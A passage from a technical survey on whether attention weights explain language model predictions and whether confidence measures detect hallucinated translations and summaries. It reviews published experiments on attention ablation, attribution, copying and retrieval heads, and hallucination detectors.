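### Removing the highest weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's decision, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

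Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. One recurrent model assigned attention weights to the sentences of each question. In 8.7% of cases, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the predicted topic and removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%. But across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in about 84% to 90% of cases, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

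Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing items in its order should change the decision after few removals. Attention order took fewer removals than random order, but gradient order often took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts where gradient order took fewer removals outnumbered those where attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. When they removed this mixing, so that each vector stood for one word, decisions changed after far fewer removals and attention did about as well as gradients.

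### What the tests do not refute

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, in which case finding another doesn't make the first one false.

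They proposed four tests of their own, using recurrent models that choose between two answers.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test gives every word equal weight. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets because attention did almost nothing there, so changing it could hardly have mattered. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

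Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights barely varied for short film reviews but varied a great deal for hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternatives Jain and Wallace found for those records less surprising.

In a third test, they trained a complete model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, though its attention weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. On IMDb reviews, the adversary scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, and their weights differed by an average of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69.

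Finally, they took the weights from each model and imposed them on a much simpler one that processes each word in isolation. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the simpler model too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
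| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the ones the simple model learned. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on the anaemia data, where they had stayed closer to the original. So the original weights were not arbitrary, but that doesn't make them a faithful explanation of the recurrent model's predictions. A dictionary of words that express approval or disgust would also help the simple model, though it would have played no part in those predictions.

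Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial model strengthens the case against reading attention as the one true account of a prediction, and they say it should give pause to anyone looking for such an account. Their objection succeeds against the broader conclusion that attention weights are uninformative.

### From classifiers to generators

None of these experiments involved a model that writes text. Jain and Wallace left translation and similar tasks for later work, and Serrano and Smith warned that their test would not transfer directly to such tasks. A changed decision is informative when a model chooses among five ratings, but almost any disturbance might change a language model's next word.

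Attention may matter more in models that generate text than in classifiers. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite earlier experiments in which equal weights made translation substantially worse, while random weights hardly affected text classification. The adversary also seems harder to train on some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversary did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But this doesn't prove that no alternative weights exist, and a transformer has hundreds of heads that could make up for a change in one.

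### Using input attribution instead

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute was about the wrong method. Researchers who used attention as an explanation mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and input attribution methods are designed to measure this. A gradient, for example, reflects the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way. Attention weights take less computation to obtain, but a gradient needs only one extra backward pass through the network, which a programmer can request with one line of code.

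A gradient-based score can measure either how sensitive an output is to an input or how much the input contributed to it. If the output is three times the input, the gradient is 3 whatever the input is, so the output is sensitive to it. But if the input is 0, it contributed nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input measures contribution, and correctly gives 0 in this case. Integrated gradients, which did well in the summarisation tests described earlier, also measures contribution.

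This is a good argument for using attribution to find important words, but attribution has its own faults. Removing a word can disrupt a model that wasn't trained on text with such gaps, and separate scores for each word can't show how the words worked together. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object more generally to explaining a model that wasn't trained to be explainable. Their Steerling-8B was trained to write by filling in masked words, so masking a word doesn't give it an unfamiliar kind of input. This solves the problem of gaps only for models trained that way.

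Removing a word from a transformer's input also changes how its heads attend to the remaining words. Huang and Chan therefore propose testing attributions twice, once letting attention change and once keeping the original attention weights, so that only the word's content is missing. Their method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies gradients by weights based on how well queries match keys, which also determines attention. It did well at finding words whose removal changes the output. Attention can therefore contribute to an attribution even if it makes a poor one by itself.

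### Attention sinks

In large language models, attention sinks are usually the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens mean. Xiao and colleagues identified them in 2023. Like the full stops in translation models, they can take up a head's attention weight when it isn't useful elsewhere.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across an attention sink while measuring how attention falls with distance. In GPT-2, the average weight on the token 95 places back was 0.0017. At 100 places back it was 0.0156, about nine times as much. In a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the weight at 100 places back was 3.7 times the weight at 5. The token 100 places back happened to be the first token of the text, so Dangal and Shakya had to exclude that distance from their analysis.

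Attention sinks can dominate an average over heads. Suppose eight of ten heads put 0.9 of their weight on the first token and none on the name the model is about to copy, while the other two put 0.8 on the name and none on the first token. The average weight is then 0.72 on the first token and 0.16 on the name, although only those two heads help the model copy the name.

Hiding the first token and rescaling the other weights would exaggerate them, as happens when a summary's attention to its document is rescaled. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors, as discussed in the previous section, is better because it reduces the sink's share without assuming which token is the sink.

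### Mixed vectors

The vector at a position also carries information from other words, which probably explains much of the 2019 results. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that handled each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on IMDb reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Some attention heads rely on information that a token's vector has picked up from earlier tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "windowpane", which Llama 2 splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy this word, some heads put their weight on "ane", whose vector by that point in the network tends to hold the meaning of the whole word. An attention map would highlight only "ane", so a reader who took it literally would miss that the head was using the whole word's meaning.

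### Heads that copy

An induction head does a simple kind of copying. If the text contains "felony counts" and later reaches "felony" again, the head puts its attention weight on "counts" and makes it more likely as the next token. This works because a head in an earlier layer has mixed information about the preceding token into each position. The vector at "counts" therefore records that "felony" came before it, and the induction head uses that record to find "counts". Xu and colleagues had suspected a similar two-step process in summarisers, but could not confirm it from their totals over all heads.

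Researchers test whether a head matters by replacing its output with zeros or its average, then comparing the damage with that from disabling random heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports this test on eight small models. Each had a head with an almost perfect induction pattern, scoring between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Disabling the highest-scoring head significantly reduced copying in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. So a head can have an almost perfect attention pattern and still be dispensable, perhaps because other heads do the same job. Disabling the layer's feed-forward block, which has no attention weights, did at least as much damage as disabling the head.

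Such tests can also produce odd results. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that disabling most other heads seemed to improve a model's ability to learn from earlier text. The measure of this ability probably rose without the model getting better at anything, because disabling the heads made ordinary prediction worse and left more tokens that the earlier text could help predict.

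Induction heads also depend on other heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling a set of heads that track the wider context made predictions worse and disrupted the induction heads' attention patterns. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm.

Models seem to need fewer induction heads when they have a separate component for copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copy head, similar to the pointer-generator's switch. In a test with repeated random sequences, these models had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15.

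Feucht and colleagues found that models have two routes for copying. They gave a model one prompt with a repeated sequence and another with nothing to copy. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. This method selects heads by their effect, regardless of their attention patterns.

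Some heads, the token heads, promoted the next token. Others promoted later parts of a word, which suggests that these heads carried the whole word. When the researchers disabled 32 of the token heads in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it exactly. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and the phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared. Llama 3 8B likewise turned a piece of Python code into a shorter program with the same meaning. Disabling the whole-word heads made the models worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. The split between the two kinds of head was less clear in a third model, Pythia 6.9B.

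In Llama 2 7B, the correlation between a head's effect on the next token and its attention to that token was 0.63, compared with 0.44 for the whole-word heads. Attention patterns therefore accounted for about 40% and 19% of the variation in effect, even after correction for the length of the value vectors. Attention is a reasonable way to look for candidate heads, but a poor substitute for testing their effects.

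### Heads that retrieve

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied how models find a fact in a long document. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. As the model copied each token from the hidden sentence into its answer, they checked whether each attention head's largest weight was on that token in the sentence. If it was for 9 of the sentence's 10 tokens, the head's retrieval score was 0.9.

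Only about 3% to 6% of attention heads had a retrieval score above 0.1. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every tested model's score on the retrieval test below 50, while disabling random heads did much less damage. In one example, the hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With its retrieval heads disabled, a Llama 2 model still wrote fluent English but recommended going to the beach.

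The effect also appeared with real documents. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads in a Mistral model lowered F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in two conditions, while disabling random heads made no significant difference. On other questions, disabling retrieval heads hardly mattered when the model answered directly from its own knowledge, but mattered a lot when it reasoned step by step first, probably because it has to keep attending to the question and its earlier steps.

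These heads' weights can show how a retrieval failed. In some errors, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. When the model made up an answer, they mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink. Weight on the sink is therefore informative if you already know that the head normally retrieves facts.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out, however, that the retrieval score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage. The model may still be using a document even when the known retrieval heads give it little attention.

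### Learning which heads to trust

Since some heads are useful for attribution and most are not, one could give each head its own coefficient. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2. The score of a source passage $s$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the statement to be explained, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient.

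Suppose one attention head gives passages A and B weights of 0.30 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.60. B has the higher average, 0.325 compared with 0.20 for A. But if the first head's weights are multiplied by 2 and the second's by 0.1 before they are added, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.16.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a random half of the source tokens from each of 2,000 examples, and repeat this 32 times per example. They then adjust the coefficients until the scores predict how these removals change the probability of the model's statement. This one-time training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new statement then takes less than half as long as a single run, whereas ContextCite, their earlier method, needs at least 32 runs per statement to get similar results.

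In one test, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the American football player Neil Rackers's shortest field goal in a match report. It answered 21 yards and listed all three of his goals. One head in layer 19 put high weight on the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the report, while two other heads attended to unrelated text. The plain average of attention weights across heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and a separate analysis that used 256 removals both picked out tokens related to the three goals.

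Across four datasets, including summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, AT2 consistently beat plain averages and gradients, and did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every statement. Plain averages did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images, with one feature for each of 1,152 heads.

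This is the strongest evidence that attention weights contain faithful information about how a language model uses its input. "Faithful" here means that the information helps predict the effects of removing passages, which is what AT2 learns to do. AT2 will therefore tend to share the weaknesses of removal, and may give a low score to a passage whose content the model had already learned in training.

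### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya instead tested the effect of increasing attention. They studied function words (articles and prepositions) and punctuation. Their earlier experiments suggested that some models depend on these tokens to keep track of context. In OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, replacing the prepositions in a stretch of 50 tokens lowered the probability of a later word by 0.094, while replacing the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.063.

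If function tokens help because of the attention they receive, increasing that attention should make them help more. Dangal and Shakya tested this by adding a constant to the score of every function token before softmax, in every head and layer. The largest constant, 2, raised the average attention weight on these tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA 3.2 1B. The researchers then checked whether the models lost less information with distance.

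| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, slightly worse at 40–90, about zero overall |

Inserting new commas between content words worked better than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information that builds up in their vectors, and that how much attention they receive matters little. A new comma adds a position where information can build up, while extra attention to an old comma only amplifies what is already there. This explanation is reasonable, but the random words were also inserted in random places, so the commas' positions may account for part of the difference.

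The attention experiment has other limits. The models have at most 3.2 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. The results for both LLaMA models come from only two random seeds, so the harm to the 3B model is preliminary. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase in attention only for tokens five places back. At the longer distances, where they most expected a benefit, the sink may have absorbed the change. The increase was also modest. Within a single head, adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to unboosted tokens by 7.4, but the average rose by at most a quarter. Because every head received the same boost, the experiment tests average attention and provides little evidence about any particular head.

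Dangal and Shakya also compare two models, but the comparison can't settle whether the loss of attention with distance determines retrieval, because the models differ in many other ways. With several facts hidden in a text, OPT-1.3B picked the right name 84% of the time at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA 3.2 1B. Dangal and Shakya take this as evidence that the loss of attention doesn't determine retrieval. But OPT's attention also fell less with distance than LLaMA's, so the model that kept more attention retrieved better, as one would expect if attention did matter.

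### What a reader can infer

An attention map averaged over all heads is at best a hint about where to look. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' earlier tests, such averages came close to the results of removal for some models but were very inaccurate for others, and a reader can't tell from the map which kind of model produced it. Anyone relying on averages should first compare them with removals on the same model and kind of task.

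An attention head's weights are more informative if researchers have already disabled that head and seen what the model can no longer do. If a known retrieval head puts its largest weight on a date in a contract just as the model writes that date, the model is probably copying it from there. The absence of such a weight is weaker evidence that the model isn't using the contract, since it may be paraphrasing the text through other heads. Choosing a head because its attention map looks sensible selects for plausible explanations, whether or not they are correct.

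An intervention can support a causal claim only about what it changed. Disabling a group of heads shows what those heads do across many texts, but explaining one word requires intervening on the text that produced it. In the football example, one could change Rackers's 21-yard goal to 19 yards and ask the question again. If the answer changes to 19, the model took the number from the report. If it stays at 21, the model may have got the number from somewhere else, even if the head in layer 19 puts a lot of weight on the new figure.

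## Does low confidence reveal bad translations and unsupported summaries?

Low token probabilities can be a sign of a bad translation, but their reliability varies widely. In one set of experiments, the correlation between token probabilities and human ratings ranged from about 0.2 to 0.65 depending on the language pair, and two studies of hallucinated translations reached opposite conclusions about whether low probabilities are a useful warning. There is less evidence for summaries. Entropy tends to rise where unsupported content begins, and a classifier that uses the attention weights of every head can separate supported from unsupported passages fairly well. Simpler rules about attention, such as distrusting a translation when attention concentrates on the end of the source sentence, mostly fail.

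### Ratings of six translation systems

Someone who can't read the source language can't check a machine translation, and there is usually no human translation to compare it with. Quality estimation means judging a translation without that comparison. Most quality estimators are separate models trained on thousands of rated translations. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the numbers a translation model already computes could be used to estimate quality instead.

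They translated Wikipedia sentences with transformers for six language pairs, and at least three professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 or less meant the translation was incorrect, and a rating above 90 meant it was perfect. The table shows how well several measures correlated with these ratings on 1,000 sentences per pair. The sign is reversed for measures such as entropy, where a high value should mean a bad translation.

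| Measure | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Sequence log-probability with dropout | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Attention entropy, all heads | 0.100 | 0.205 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
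| Attention entropy, best head | 0.255 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 0.636 | 0.241 | 0.168 |
| Best trained estimator | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

Sequence log-probability accounts for about 42% of the variance in the Romanian–English ratings but only 4% in the English–German ones. Much of this gap arises because the English–German translations varied less in quality. That model had 23.7 million training pairs and rarely did badly, so the middle half of its ratings fell between 81 and 93, compared with 50 to 92 for Romanian–English. Small differences between mostly good translations are hard to detect, and even the best of the trained estimators reached a correlation of only 0.273 with the English–German ratings.

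Attention entropy did worst when averaged over all heads. High entropy doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a correctly translated word can depend on several source words. The best single head did much better, and for Romanian it nearly matched log-probability. But Fomicheva and colleagues needed the human ratings to find that head, and the measure is supposed to work without them.

### Repeating the prediction with parts switched off

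Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and repeats the prediction, on the theory that a well-founded prediction should stay about the same when some units are off.

Fomicheva and colleagues scored each translation 30 times with a dropout rate of 30% and averaged the sequence log-probabilities. This average correlated with the ratings better than the ordinary score did for every language pair. The variance across the 30 runs correlated with them less well than the ordinary score did for every pair, because it doesn't measure how probable the translation was.

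They also had the model write a new translation on each run and measured how similar the results were. For an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika, the model's ordinary output was "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". With dropout, "candle" became "penny" in one version and "carpenter" in another, and a third version began "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel". A good translation about a split between internal and external viewpoints hardly changed, except that "split" sometimes became "gap". This similarity measure was the best of all for Sinhala and Nepali, at 0.513 and 0.600, ahead of the trained estimators. But it requires writing many extra translations, while the averaged score only requires rescoring one.

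Dropout also helped distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text. For Estonian, the researchers compared sentences from the same source as the training data with the 500 Wikipedia sentences least like the training data. The ordinary sequence log-probability was almost the same for both, at −0.440 and −0.445. With dropout, it was −0.592 for the familiar sentences and −0.685 for the Wikipedia sentences. However, dropout needs direct access to the network, so someone who only receives log-probabilities from a commercial service can't use it.

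### Two translations with almost the same score

An average log-probability can miss a large difference in translation quality. In one pair of Estonian–English translations, the raters gave the first 62 and the second 1. Their sequence log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the much worse translation had the slightly higher log-probability.

The probabilities of individual tokens were very different. In the bad translation, common function words had very high probabilities and content words had low ones, and the two largely cancelled out.

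The standard deviation of the log-probabilities measures this unevenness. It is 0 when all the words are equally probable and grows as their probabilities differ. Fomicheva and colleagues found that it correlated with ratings better than the average did for German, Chinese and Sinhala, but slightly worse for the other three pairs, including Estonian, so unevenness doesn't always indicate a bad translation. A later section discusses the alternative of marking improbable words individually.

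### Searching for hallucinated translations

Some machine translations have little or nothing to do with their source. Given a German sentence about moving into a hotel room and opening the windows to admire the view, one model wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Such hallucinations are rare, so earlier researchers often provoked them by corrupting the input. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) looked for naturally occurring ones in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*.

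The researchers trained a German–English transformer on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. For each of several detection methods, they picked translations with suspicious scores. Professional translators judged 2,048 of the resulting 3,415 translations to be correct and found lesser errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations: 118 with no connection to the source, 90 with a weak one, and 86 that repeated words or phrases, such as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia".

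Sequence log-probability found more hallucinations than any other method that works without a human translation. It did about as well as COMET, a trained metric that compares the output with a human translation. COMET-QE, a version that doesn't need the human translation, found less than half as many. COMET-QE detected most of the less severe errors but did not score hallucinations as worse, possibly because such metrics are trained on few terrible translations. A simple check for repeated phrases raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 repetitive hallucinations.

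This is good evidence that sequence log-probability detects hallucinations better than the other methods, but it provides little information about how many hallucinations all the methods miss. The dataset includes only translations that at least one method flagged, so it would omit any hallucination that every method missed. The results also come from one small transformer and one language pair.

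Dropout also helped repair bad translations. The researchers took 200 translations with low sequence log-probabilities, used dropout to generate ten alternatives for each, and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. So in most cases the model could translate the sentence but had gone wrong in that particular run.

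### Attention on the end of the sentence

Several researchers had suggested that a translation is probably hallucinated if the model puts most of its attention on the token that marks the end of the source sentence. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins tested this with cross-attention from the decoder's last layer, averaged over its heads. Almost all the translations with the most attention on the end marker were correct. This fits Ferrando and Costa-jussà's explanation that a model attends to the end marker whenever the English it has already written largely determines the next word, which also happens in good translations.

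A related measure did much better, second only to sequence log-probability. It is the proportion of source tokens that receive a total attention of less than 0.2 over the whole translation.

Suppose the source has ten tokens plus an end marker, the translation has ten tokens, and the end marker gets 0.7 of the weight at every step. The other source tokens share the remaining 0.3 per step, or 3 in total. If each of them gets 0.3 when the model translates it, none falls below the 0.2 threshold. If a comma gets all 3, the other nine tokens count as ignored. The end marker gets the same weight in both cases, but in the second the model gives no attention to most of the sentence.

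The measure can therefore detect attention concentrated on any uninformative token, including punctuation. It also detects translations that leave out part of the source, because the omitted words receive little attention. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins still recommend sequence log-probability, which caught nearly all the hallucinations that this measure did and doesn't require interpreting attention.

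### Comparing attention with that of good translations

Both attention measures test for a pattern chosen in advance. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, instead measure how unusual a translation's attention is. They average the attention over all steps of the translation into one distribution over the source tokens, then calculate how much work it would take to turn that distribution into another, where work is the amount of weight moved multiplied by the distance.

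The simplest detector measures how much attention weight would have to move between source tokens to make the distribution uniform. A move between any two tokens counts equally, so the score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and uniform weights. For four source tokens with weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 0.60, because the first token would have to lose 0.60 to reach the uniform weight of 0.25.

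A second detector compares the new translation's attention with attention from translations that COMET rated highly. From a set of 250,000, it takes up to 1,000 whose length is within 10% of the new translation's and averages the distances to the four closest, since a good translation should resemble at least a few other good ones. The combined detector uses the first score when attention is extremely concentrated and the second score otherwise.

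The table shows the results on the same 3,415 translations. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a random hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a random translation that isn't a hallucination, so guessing gives 50. The last column shows how many of the other translations a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms |
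|---|---|---|
| Share of ignored source tokens | 79.4 | 72.8% |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.4 | 59.0% |
| Distance from uniform attention | 80.4 | 72.2% |
| Distance from good translations | 84.2 | 48.2% |
| Combined distance | 87.2 | 47.6% |
| CometKiwi (trained quality estimator) | 87.0 | 53.6% |
| LaBSE (compares sentence meanings) | 91.7 | 26.9% |

The combined detector beat log-probability mainly on repetitive translations, with an AUROC of 85.7 compared with 71.1. Both did very well when the translation had no connection to the source (96.6 and 95.6) and less well when the connection was weak (78.9 and 80.2).

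None of these detectors is accurate enough to reject translations automatically. To catch 265 of the 294 hallucinations, the combined detector would also flag about 1,480 of the other 3,121 translations. The false alarm rate should be lower on ordinary text, because these translations were selected for looking suspicious. But hallucinations are far rarer in ordinary text, so most warnings could still be false. LaBSE, a model trained to match sentences with their translations, did best overall but has to be run in addition to the translation model.

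### Which source words contribute

Voita and colleagues' tests with unrelated sentence openings led them to suggest that a hallucinating model uses its source too little. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues used the same attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to test this idea on hallucinations that a model had produced on its own.

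They first provoked hallucinations by misspelling or capitalising words in English sentences or by inserting a random token at the start. In 2,200 cases, the Chinese translation had almost nothing in common with the translation of the unaltered sentence. The source contributed slightly more to these translations than to the normal ones, which contradicts the earlier suggestion. The end marker's contribution was about the same in both (10.8% of the source's, compared with 11.2%).

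Different source words contribute as a normal translation proceeds, but in the hallucinations the same few tokens, mostly near the beginning of the source sentence, kept contributing step after step.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues used these patterns to build a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters. They trained it on provoked hallucinations, then tested it on natural ones. Bilingual annotators had identified 189 natural hallucinations among 423 German–English translations and 111 among 408 English–Chinese ones. The table gives AUROC scores.

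| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model's probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
| Classifier using attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Classifier using source contributions | 91.4 | 96.5 |

The two classifiers use the same features, so attribution provided better information than averaged attention. Most of the benefit came from measuring how little the contributions changed between steps. Without that feature, the scores fell to 76.6 and 80.0.

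The score for probability is much lower than the 83.4 that sequence log-probability got in the earlier study. For German–English it is below 50, so hallucinations tended to have higher probabilities than the other translations. A likely reason is that Guerreiro, Voita and Martins tested their model on the kind of text it had trained on, whereas Xu, Agrawal and colleagues took the German sentences from European Union legislation, which was unlike most of their model's training data. They noticed that a hallucination made of common words could have a higher probability than a faithful translation with rare words. The Estonian experiment also supports this explanation, since ordinary log-probability hardly changed on unfamiliar text.

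The two studies also chose their examples differently. Low probability could qualify a translation for the first dataset but not the second. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately. Until someone does, it is safer to check sequence log-probability on a sample of the text in question than to assume either result applies.

Even the best classifier performed poorly when hallucinations were rare. Among translations of 10,000 ordinary news sentences, only 9 of the 20 it rated most suspicious were hallucinations. Requiring agreement with LASER, another model that compares sentence meanings, raised precision to 89%, but the two together flagged only nine translations.

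### Translation with large language models

The hallucination experiments used small encoder-decoder transformers. More recent work tests whether log-probability tracks translation quality in language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it does not analyze hallucinations separately.

In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025), Wu, Lei and Monz studied Tower, a family of language models specialised for translation. For English–German, they compared the models' average log-probabilities with expert translators' ratings, using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. The correlation was around 0.52, and rose to about 0.54 as they trained the models on more good translations. Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but hardly changed the correlation. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.208 from 2020,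 because the translations, ratings and statistics differ.

Wu, Lei and Monz then trained the models to make their log-probabilities match translation quality more closely. They scored 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences with a large version of CometKiwi, and used a training objective that rewards correlation between the scores and the log-probabilities. After this training, the 13-billion-parameter model's log-probabilities agreed with the experts better than an earlier CometKiwi model did. The translations also improved. Human judges compared 200 English–Chinese translations by a related 7-billion-parameter model, and preferred the newly trained version 106 times and the original 32 times.

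This shows that a model can learn from a quality estimator to make its log-probability a good quality score, but not that an ordinary language model's probabilities are equally informative. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that a translation model's log-probabilities correlated poorly with human ratings of English–German translations from 2023. A Tower-based estimator, which scores each token as the translation proceeds, had twice the correlation.

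*Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) scored English–German translations by multiplying each translation's token probabilities. These scores also correlated weakly with human ratings, at 0.197 and 0.165 for two encoder-decoder models. One problem is that several good wordings can share the probability at a step, as the next section explains. When Dinh and Niehues gave each leading candidate the combined probability of all the leading candidates, the correlations rose to 0.370 and 0.297.

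### Where unsupported content begins in a summary

A summary can be mostly accurate but contain one invented detail, so researchers have looked at single tokens and short passages as well as whole outputs. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used 500 XSum articles with human-written summaries in which every passage unsupported by the article was marked. They fed these summaries to BART and a smaller transformer and recorded the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position.

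For BART, average entropy was 2.39 at supported tokens, 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported stretch, and 2.45 over the rest of the stretch. The smaller model followed the same pattern, with averages of 3.69, 4.20 and 3.74. The paper's appendix swaps the two models' figures, but the labels used here are probably right, since BART also gave the summaries' tokens higher probabilities. If a summary names a person whom the article never mentions, any rise in entropy will therefore probably come at the start of the name, and averaging over the whole summary would mostly hide it.

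An important limitation of the experiment is that people wrote the summaries and the models only predicted their text. The unsupported content was mostly information that a journalist knew but left out of the rest of the article. Van der Poel and colleagues therefore showed that entropy is higher where a person adds outside information, which may not be where a model would invent something. They also didn't control for grammar. A name or figure often starts a new phrase, and the experiments with PEGASUS and BART showed that entropy tends to be higher there even when the content is supported.

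They used the finding to change how the models write. When entropy reaches a threshold $\tau$, their method changes each candidate's score from $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to

$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \lambda \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The second probability comes from a language model that isn't given the article, so the change favours words that the article makes more likely. Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.30 with the article and 0.20 without it, while "drink-driver" has 0.20 and 0.01. With $\lambda$ at 0.66, close to the value for BART, the scores are −0.14 and 1.43, so "drink-driver" ranks above "man". In one real example, the method changed the opening of BART's summary from "A man" to "A drink-driver", and according to the article, the man had been drinking.

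Overall, the benefit was small. For BART, one automatic measure of factual accuracy rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The researchers trust the first more because it was designed for XSum, but they had no human judges. Using high entropy as a sign that unsupported content is starting has therefore not clearly made summaries more accurate.

### Attention to the source and to the model's own words

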